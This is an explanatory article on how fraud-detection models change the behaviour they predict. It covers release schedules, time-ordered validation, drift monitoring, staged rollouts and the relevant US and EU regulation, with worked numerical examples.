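An operator can update a model without releasing it, and only a release changes how people behave. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two release schedules. Under greedy deployment, the operator updates the model after each new case and releases every update. Under lazy deployment, the operator also updates the model after each case but collects many cases between releases.

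Both approaches converge to the stable model under the conditions of the 2020 theorem. According to the paper's bounds, a greedy operator needs about 100 times as many cases and releases to reduce the average squared distance from the stable model to a hundredth of its previous value. For the same reduction, a lazy operator who makes each wait proportional to the square of the number of releases so far needs only about 10 times as many releases, but about 1,000 times as many cases.

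In simulations, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. In one simulation, the model predicted a single number θ, and the average outcome was 10 + εθ. When ε is 0.2, the stable prediction is 12.5. A first prediction of 10 produces outcomes that average 12, so a greedy operator soon gets close to the stable prediction. When ε is 0.9, the stable prediction is 100, but a first prediction of 10 produces outcomes that average only 19. A greedy operator moves part of the way to 19 before the next release shifts the target again, while a lazy operator gets close to 19 before releasing and so makes more progress with each release.

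The researchers found the same pattern in the lender simulation described earlier. Lazy deployment did clearly better when applicants responded very strongly, although the theory provides no guarantees at that strength. Kehrenberg and colleagues list later work that extends the convergence results to other training methods and to responses that change over time.

For payments, lazy deployment is usually more realistic. Greedy deployment requires the outcome of each case before the next release, but an issuer may wait weeks for a dispute. Offenders also need time to react, so payments made just after a release mostly reflect their response to the previous model. Waiting gives the issuer data on how offenders respond to the current model.

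### Reweighting existing classifiers

An operator can also adjust part of a system quickly and leave the rest alone. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that combines the risk scores of several existing classifiers. It doesn't retrain those classifiers. When the true outcome of an order arrives, it changes how much weight each one gets:

new weights = old weights + aK(z − y)

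Here z is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order, and y is the probability of fraud the system predicted. Each classifier has its own K, which sets the size of the correction and is larger when the weights are less certain. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 0.5 and a K of 0.2, and an order with a predicted probability of 30 percent turns out to be fraud. If a is 1, the weight rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 to 0.64. A larger a makes new orders count for more, and when a is above 2, old orders gradually lose their influence.

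FraudFox also defends against offenders who probe for weaknesses. Butler and colleagues observe that such offenders tend to gather just below the boundary at which the system sends an order to an investigator, so the system gives the most weight to outcomes near that boundary.

The boundary depends on an order's price. Suppose Amazon earns a 10 percent margin on an honest order and loses 90 percent of the price on a fraudulent one. Suppose also that an investigation costs $5 and that wrongly investigating a customer costs another $20. Under Butler and colleagues' formula, Amazon should investigate a $500 order if its probability of fraud is above about 14 percent, and a $50 order only if it is above about 43 percent.

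Weighting these orders most heavily helps the system detect a new disguise early, but it also gives offenders more influence over the training data, since they can choose to place orders near the boundary. If some of their frauds go undiscovered, the system will learn from wrong labels where those labels affect it most.

Butler and colleagues tested the reweighting on synthetic data with one nearly perfect classifier and one nearly useless one, which swapped roles partway through. FraudFox recovered from the swap, and did so faster when it was set to forget old data, while a system with fixed weights never recovered. FraudFox trains in minutes and is in use at Amazon. A chart shows lower fraud losses after its launch, but Butler and colleagues don't say how much lower. Reweighting can't catch a new kind of fraud if none of the existing classifiers can recognise it.

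### What payment firms say they do

Fraud detection companies advertise rapid updates. When Stripe launched the second version of Radar, its fraud product, it said it trained and evaluated new models every day. On a 2021 product page, it said its infrastructure allowed daily retraining. In its current documentation, Stripe promises to retrain models customised for individual businesses as products, customers and fraud patterns change, but gives no interval. Whitworth (2018), in *Continuous model deployment*, said the British company Ravelin released new models many times a week, whereas a few releases a quarter were normal elsewhere.

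A company that trains a model every day may release new ones less often, and none of these statements shows how much fraud more frequent retraining prevents. Stripe reported that Radar's new models reduced fraud by more than 25 percent in early tests, but the company had also added hundreds of signals and changed its algorithms.

In the simple schedule above, daily retraining is best only if each retraining costs about £20. A large processor can justify paying far more, and automation reduces the cost. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that removing one component of its model in 2022 cut training time by more than 85 percent, to under two hours. If the whole cost of retraining fell by 85 percent, the best interval in the example would shrink from four weeks to about a week and a half. Whitworth also quoted the software developer Martin Fowler's advice that if something is hard, you should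 do it more often. On that view, releasing frequently lowers the cost of each release.

Besides using computing resources, retraining can disrupt the businesses that rely on a model's scores. Sift gives online businesses a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each event, and many of them block or review everything above a chosen threshold. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, explains that even a more accurate model can cause problems by shifting the scores. If the share of events above a business's threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, its reviewers suddenly have three times as much work. Before a launch, Sift runs the old and new models on separate samples of events and looks for large changes at each threshold. It then adjusts the scores or warns the customer.

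Goldstein (2022), in *Continuous ML Improvements @ Sift Scale*, notes that some Sift customers want a given score to keep meaning the same risk, while others want it to keep blocking the same share of orders. Sift can't do both when the base rate changes, so its release process includes consulting customers and planning how to reverse a change. Sift says it updates its models continuously, and it uses online learning to adjust to sudden shifts between retrainings.

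### Outpacing offenders or learning their last disguise

Frequent updates can make a model worse if it loses the ability to detect old fraud while learning to detect new fraud, as happened with the retrained filter in the 2004 spam simulation.

A hypothetical example shows when speed helps. Offenders switch between two methods, each time four weeks after the detector starts to catch the one they are using. A detector trained only on the newest labels catches 80 percent of fraud by the method in those labels and 20 percent by the other. A detector trained on all past fraud catches 60 percent by either method. The issuer retrains continuously at no cost.

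If labels take eight weeks to arrive, each of the offenders' methods works well for eight weeks before the first detector learns to catch it. Offenders switch four weeks later, so the detector is effective for four weeks out of every 12 and averages 40 percent recall, compared with 60 percent for the detector with the longer memory. If labels take one week, the first detector is effective for four weeks out of every five and its recall rises to 68 percent. The two detectors have equal recall when labels take two weeks, which is half the time offenders need to switch. With slower labels, even a continuously retrained detector mostly learns a disguise that offenders are about to abandon or have already abandoned.

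Frequent changes may still help against offenders who learn slowly, such as the man who spent months working out a Kenyan phone lender's formula. If the lender had changed it substantially every month, much of what he had learned would have been out of date. But retraining on similar data may produce nearly the same formula, in which case even daily retraining would not have stopped him.

A card issuer can update its model quickly and still detect old fraud methods if it keeps examples of them in the training data, even when the methods seem to have disappeared. Keeping these examples somewhat lowers recall on the current method, as in the example. This tradeoff is worthwhile when offenders can return to an old method faster than the issuer can get labels showing that they have.

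## How to validate and monitor a model that changes its data

A test set records how people behaved while an earlier model was in use. People will react to the new model once it is deployed, and past data cannot include those reactions.

Comparing a new model with the current one on recent data tends to make the new model look better than it is. Suppose a card issuer has used a fraud detector for a year, and offenders have learned to keep their payments just below its threshold. The issuer builds a candidate that relies on other signals, which offenders have had no reason to disguise, and tests both models on last month's payments. The candidate catches far more fraud. Part of its lead may be real improvement, but part exists only because offenders have adapted to the current model and not to the candidate. That second part will shrink once the candidate goes live, and the issuer can't tell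 from the test how large it is.

Tests on past data can still identify a model that would fail even if nobody responded to it, as long as the issuer orders the data by time.

### Testing on later data

Engineers often shuffle their records and set aside a random fifth for testing. The model then trains on some payments made after the ones it is tested on, which can't happen in live use. Payments from a single stolen card may also end up in both the training and test sets.

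For a realistic test, the issuer should train the model on one period and test it on a later one, with a gap between them as long as the label delay. If labels take two months, a model that goes live on 1 June can learn only from payments made before April, so the test should use payments up to the end of March for training and payments made in June for testing. The issuer also has to rebuild its records as they stood on 1 June. A March payment that the cardholder didn't dispute until July still counted as honest then. Features such as the number of past frauds at a shop must likewise leave out frauds discovered later.

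Suppose offenders switch to a new method every three months. A detector catches 80 percent of fraud that uses methods in its training data and 20 percent of fraud that uses other methods. Labels take two months to arrive.

| Test | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| Random split | 80% |
| Next month, no gap | 60% |
| Later month, two-month gap | 20% |

With a random split, every fraud method appears in the training data. Without a gap, the method is new in one test month out of three. With the gap, the latest method in the training data is always one that offenders have already abandoned. Only the figure from the test with the gap matches what the issuer would get in practice.

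Security researchers met this problem in malware detection. In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues presented TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware classifiers. Earlier studies had reported that Android classifiers scored up to 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Pendlebury and colleagues tested three classifiers on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period and concluded that biased experiments had inflated the earlier results. Their framework requires every training app to be older than every test app. Harmful and harmless apps must also come from the same period, since a classifier could otherwise separate them by age. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, because that share affects precision. For example, the fraud detector that had 24 percent precision at a base rate of 0.2 percent would have 99 percent on a test set that was half fraud.

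*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, reports a time-ordered test on nine months of card transactions from one large bank, with more than three million transactions a month. The researchers trained a fraud detector on the first two months and tested it, without retraining, on months four to nine. Between the fourth month and the ninth, the share of fraud it caught, measured by value, fell by 56 percent, and its false positives tripled. A random split would have put payments from all nine months into the training data and hidden much of this decline.

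### Estimating a decline before labels arrive

After releasing a model, an issuer gets some labels within days, when investigators check flagged payments, and others only when cardholders dispute payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, recommended handling the two kinds separately, because the detector selects the cases that investigators check. The quick labels let the issuer track precision, but they include none of the frauds the detector missed. If offenders learn to avoid flags, the issuer will find out from the disputes.

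Sethi and colleagues tried to shorten the wait with a system called PRODEM, in which a second model predicts the detector's mistakes. The second model can be larger and slower because it doesn't have to approve payments in real time. It learns which kinds of payment the detector gets wrong from the third month of data, which wasn't used to build the detector, and then estimates the chance of a mistake on each new payment. PRODEM counts likely mistakes among flagged payments as false positives and those among unflagged payments as missed frauds. It raises an alarm when, for example, estimated false positives exceed 125 percent of their starting level.

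Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on the transactions and on a second dataset of about five million card accounts a month. These are the changes over the six test months:

| | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions: share of fraud value caught | −56% | −34% |
| Transactions: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value caught | −32% | −51% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

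On both datasets, PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month, a month before the best of four simpler methods. It tracked false positives fairly well but was much less reliable on missed fraud, where it underestimated one decline and overestimated the other. The formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the true amount of fraud, which an issuer doesn't know until the labels arrive.

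The test was easier than live use would be. Sethi and colleagues put the label delay at one to six months but left no gap between the training and test periods. With a six-month delay, an issuer would not have all the labels it needed to train the second model until the ninth month, the last one in the test. The bank had also declined about half of the transactions in the first dataset, and a declined transaction gets no label.

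PRODEM's dependence on past mistakes is a more serious weakness against offenders. The second model flags a payment as risky when it resembles payments the detector previously misclassified. If offenders disguise fraud in a way that is absent from both models' training data, both may fail to flag it. This kind of early warning is probably more useful for detecting changes among honest customers, which increase false positives, than for detecting a new method of fraud.

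### Choosing what to monitor

Complete labels can also mislead if the model's predictions changed the outcomes. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats monitoring as the causal question of how well the model predicts what would happen under a given treatment. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction either books an early follow-up appointment or doesn't.

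Suppose the model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would return if nobody intervened, so its precision without treatment is 50 percent. Doctors book appointments for 180 of the flagged patients, which halves their risk. On average, 45 of those patients return, along with 10 of the other 20, so the precision calculated from the hospital's records is 27.5 percent. If doctors later lost trust in the model and booked only 60 appointments, 30 more patients would return on average, and the recorded precision would rise to 42.5 percent even though the model had not improved.

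The hospital can remove this effect by randomising who gets an appointment and weighting the results, as Stripe does with released payments. It can also estimate from ordinary records how likely each patient was to get an appointment. That works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, which the hospital can't verify. It also fails for patients whom doctors always treat, and there may be more such patients when the model is accurate and doctors follow it closely.

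The hospital must also decide what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues compare three conditions that it could monitor:

- The model's average precision, and the matching figure for patients it doesn't flag, stay above a set level.
- Both figures stay above set levels within each of several chosen groups of patients.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient.

Their alarms keep a running total of the model's shortfall in precision. If the required precision is 50 percent, each wrong flag adds 0.5 to the total and each correct flag subtracts 0.5, so thirty wrong flags and ten correct ones raise it by 10. An alarm goes off when the increase since any earlier date exceeds a limit, so even a small decline will trigger it eventually.

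In simulations, the researchers suddenly raised patients' risk of readmission and measured how soon each alarm went off. An alarm based on the raw records was the fastest when the risk rose for every patient, but only because the recorded precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the alarms that corrected for treatment, the one based on extreme predictions consistently detected the most problems.

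Randomising treatment helped detect the change when it affected patients with appointments, whom the hospital otherwise saw less often, but slowed detection when it affected patients without them. Feng and colleagues concluded that a hospital in this position could reasonably watch for extreme predictions in its ordinary records without randomising.

The hospital observes an outcome for every patient, but a card issuer doesn't observe one for the payments it blocks. The issuer therefore can't rely on its ordinary records to validate its model, and needs to let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block.

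### Finding out whether the model caused the drift

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment called CheckerBoard detection to test whether the model's predictions are the cause. The operator temporarily replaces the predictions with a preset pattern and changes the pattern on a schedule. Drift caused by the predictions should follow that schedule, while drift caused by a holiday season or a new payment app should not.

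1. **Assign predictions.** The operator divides cases into groups by the value of one feature, such as payments below and above £50. It predicts "fraud" for every payment in one group and "honest" for every payment in the other.
2. **Swap the labels.** After a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, the groups exchange predictions. The swaps continue until the end of the test, after 100,000 cases.
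3. **Compare densities.** Within each stretch of 1,000 cases, the operator compares the first 100 with the last 100. It measures how common each class has become where the pattern predicted it correctly and where it did not. A statistical test then checks whether these two sets of changes differ.

If blocking drives offenders away, fraud should become rarer in whichever group the operator is treating as fraud, and recover there after the swap.

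Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated data with self-fulfilling feedback, but also on the self-defeating kind that matters most for fraud. With self-defeating feedback, the method detected strong feedback in at least 94 percent of runs, moderate feedback in half and very weak feedback in 4 percent. It also raised a false alarm in 10 percent of runs without feedback, and in up to 20 percent across all the experiments, far more than expected at a significance level of 1 percent.

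Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. A slower change could still make the method give wrong results if a cluster of cases drifted from one group to the other between swaps. The researchers also tried two standard drift alarms, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN detected performative drift well when the deployed model caused it, but it can't distinguish performative drift from other drift. DDM missed the drift because it reacts only to rising error, and self-fulfilling feedback didn't make the model less accurate.

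When the researchers tested CheckerBoard detection on 284,807 card payments, 0.172 percent of them fraudulent, it missed the artificial feedback they had added, whatever its strength. They attribute this to the rarity of fraud. At that rate, about 84 percent of 100-payment windows contain no fraud. An average of 20 frauds per window would require windows of about 11,600 payments.

Live use would also be very expensive. If a card issuer ran the pattern on 100,000 payments and treated half of them as fraud, it would block about 49,900 honest ones. At £20 each, that would cost nearly £1 million. The method also requires the true class of every case, and the blocked payments would have no labels.

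The issuer could limit the harm by applying the pattern to only some payments and leaving the rest to its fraud detector. In the simulations, drift detection suffered little when a model that guessed at random handled up to 75 percent of cases. When the model itself caused drift, detection already dropped with the model handling 25 percent. Once people had fully adapted to the model, there was no further drift to detect.

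A gentler experiment could use the same schedule without arbitrary blocks. The issuer could raise its threshold slightly for one random group of shops, lower it for another, and swap the two after offenders have had time to respond. This would wrongly block far fewer customers. But offenders would respond less to small changes in the threshold, so the experiment would need many more payments and would work best soon after a change of model.

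### Changing a threshold in safe steps

An operator can also prepare for a response that it can't measure in advance. In the method of Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, the operator starts with a threshold so strict that the model can do no damage, then loosens it in steps. At each step, it may go only as far as this condition allows:

estimated loss + sampling margin + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ α

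The estimated loss is the loss the new threshold would have produced on the latest data, and α is the highest average loss the operator will accept. The sampling margin covers chance error. The last term covers people's response to the change, where τ is the operator's estimate of how strongly that response can affect the loss.

Suppose α is 0.30, the sampling margin is 0.03 and τ is 1.5. If the loss at the new threshold, estimated from the latest data, is 0.12, that leaves 0.15 for any extra loss caused by the response to the change. The operator may therefore move the threshold by at most 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.1. The operator then collects new data and repeats the calculation, stopping when the next permitted step is too small to matter.

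Li and colleagues proved that, with a probability the operator chooses, every threshold along the way keeps the loss within α, and the final one is not much stricter than necessary. The proof requires τ to be at least as large as the true strength of the response, which the operator usually must guess from knowledge of the field. A high guess is safe but requires more steps. In a credit-scoring simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them accepted. The true strength was at most 1.38, and the final loss stayed within the limit even with τ at 0.5. Li and colleagues specified the applicants' response themselves, so the simulation doesn't show what margin real applicants or offenders would require.

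For payments, the method requires random release, and each step must last long enough for offenders to respond and for labels to arrive. If offenders take four weeks to respond and labels then take eight weeks to arrive, ten steps would take more than two years, so an issuer would have to start from its current threshold and take only a few steps.

### When a trial misleads

Operators often try a model on part of the population before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how misleading such a trial can be when people respond to predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. For example, a navigation company might test a model in San Francisco, where drivers follow its forecasts and make them come true. When the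 company releases the model across the whole Bay Area, drivers elsewhere act against the forecasts and make them wrong. Retraining on the San Francisco data would only have fitted the model more closely to an unrepresentative response.

The researchers illustrated their results with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3 percent) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. The records didn't include real predictions, so the researchers treated these changes as responses to a hypothetical model that assigned people to job training. Under the theory's assumptions, with 95 percent confidence, the model's error in the whole population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.30. On the same scale, a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has an error of 0.69.

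Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.30 limit, and the 3 percent of people who changed account for the other 0.29. A sample ten times as large would hardly reduce the limit if the same share of people changed. The limit describes the worst response compatible with the assumptions, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

The guarantee gets looser as more people change, which the paper describes as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The paper suggests using the trial to estimate how many people respond. Its strongest guarantee for the model itself applies to the version trained before anyone responded, though that version won't necessarily perform best.

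A small trial of a fraud detector is likely to overstate how much fraud it will catch after full release. If an issuer uses a new detector on 1 percent of payments, an offender who makes a hundred attempts encounters it about once and has little reason to study it. The detector might catch 75 percent of fraud in the trial and 40 percent some months after full release, as in the opening example. Because a larger trial gives offenders more reason to adapt, the issuer could raise the share in stages, perhaps from 1 percent to 10 and then 50, and compare the new detector with the old one at each stage. If the new detector loses its advantage as its share grows, offenders are probably responding to it, since a seasonal change would usually affect both detectors.

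### A protocol for releasing a detector

No single test covers both ordinary drift and the response to a new model, so an issuer has to combine several, starting with the ones that put no customers at risk.

| Step | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on later data, with a gap for label delay | Damage from outside drift and late labels | Any response to the new model |
| Run silently beside the old model | Faults in live data, a jump in the number of flags, extra frauds the new model would catch | Any response to the new model, or the outcomes of payments the old model blocks |
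| Release to a growing random share | The effect on losses, and early signs of adaptation | How offenders will behave once they meet the new model everywhere |
| Release fully, but keep random release and a small comparison group | Later adaptation, and the true number of wrongful blocks | Fraud that has moved to other issuers |

In a silent run, the new model scores live payments but the old model makes every decision. Suppose the new model would flag 3,000 payments in a month, of which the old one blocks 2,400. The other 600 go through and get labels. If 200 of them prove fraudulent, the issuer knows that the new model would have stopped 200 frauds that the old one missed, and blocked 400 honest payments that the old one let through. But the issuer doesn't learn how many of the payments that only the old model blocks are fraudulent, unless it releases some at random.

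For the live trial, the issuer should assign each card or customer to one model, rather than assigning each payment separately. Otherwise, an offender whose payment fails can try the same card again and may get the other model.

A small trial limits the damage from a bad model but may be too small to measure its losses. The issuer in the opening example misses 500 frauds per million payments. In a month, a 5 percent share would contain about 25 missed frauds, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 5. A 20 percent improvement, from 25 to 20, would be indistinguishable from chance. If each model handled half of all payments, the new model would miss 200 frauds and the old one 250, a difference more than twice what chance typically produces. The early stages of a rollout can therefore reveal a disastrous model, but a moderate improvement is detectable only in later stages.

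The issuer should judge the trial by losses as well as precision. The table applies the earlier costs of £200 per missed fraud and £20 per wrongly blocked payment to the three cases in the opening example.

| | At launch | Half the offenders leave | Half leave, the rest adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 33% | 21% |
| Cost of missed fraud | £100,000 | £50,000 | £120,000 |
| Cost of wrongful blocks | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
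| Total monthly loss | £130,000 | £80,000 | £150,000 |

Precision falls both when offenders leave and when the remaining ones adapt, but total losses fall in the first case and rise in the second. The issuer learns about most missed frauds from disputes, though only after the label delay, and can estimate wrongful blocks by releasing a random sample of the transactions it would have blocked. Losses also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so the issuer has to compare them with losses over the same period on the cards that the old model still protects. This comparison exaggerates the new model's benefit if offenders whom it stops move to those cards.

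### What regulators require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. Regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

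The guidance supports several steps of the protocol. It lists tests on later data among the methods a bank may use, and sound validation, as it describes it, includes regular monitoring and comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. Its list of changes that monitoring should consider includes new products, clients and market conditions, but not the effects of the model itself. A bank that followed the guidance literally could compare a detector's predictions with outcomes that the detector had prevented or hidden.

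The guidance excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so a hand-written rule that blocks certain payments might not count as a model, even though offenders can adapt to it just as they do to a statistical one. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of America's national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

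Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The Act exempts most fraud detectors from this requirement. The wording fits a credit model that keeps learning from the results of its own decisions, but it is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that a lender retrains offline and releases as a new version.

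The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Anti-money-laundering systems are not normally high-risk either, unless the operator also intends them to assess creditworthiness. A payment fraud detector is therefore usually exempt from the rule on feedback loops, even if it repeatedly blocks the same customers by mistake.

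The rule does not yet bind lenders. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes credit scoring.
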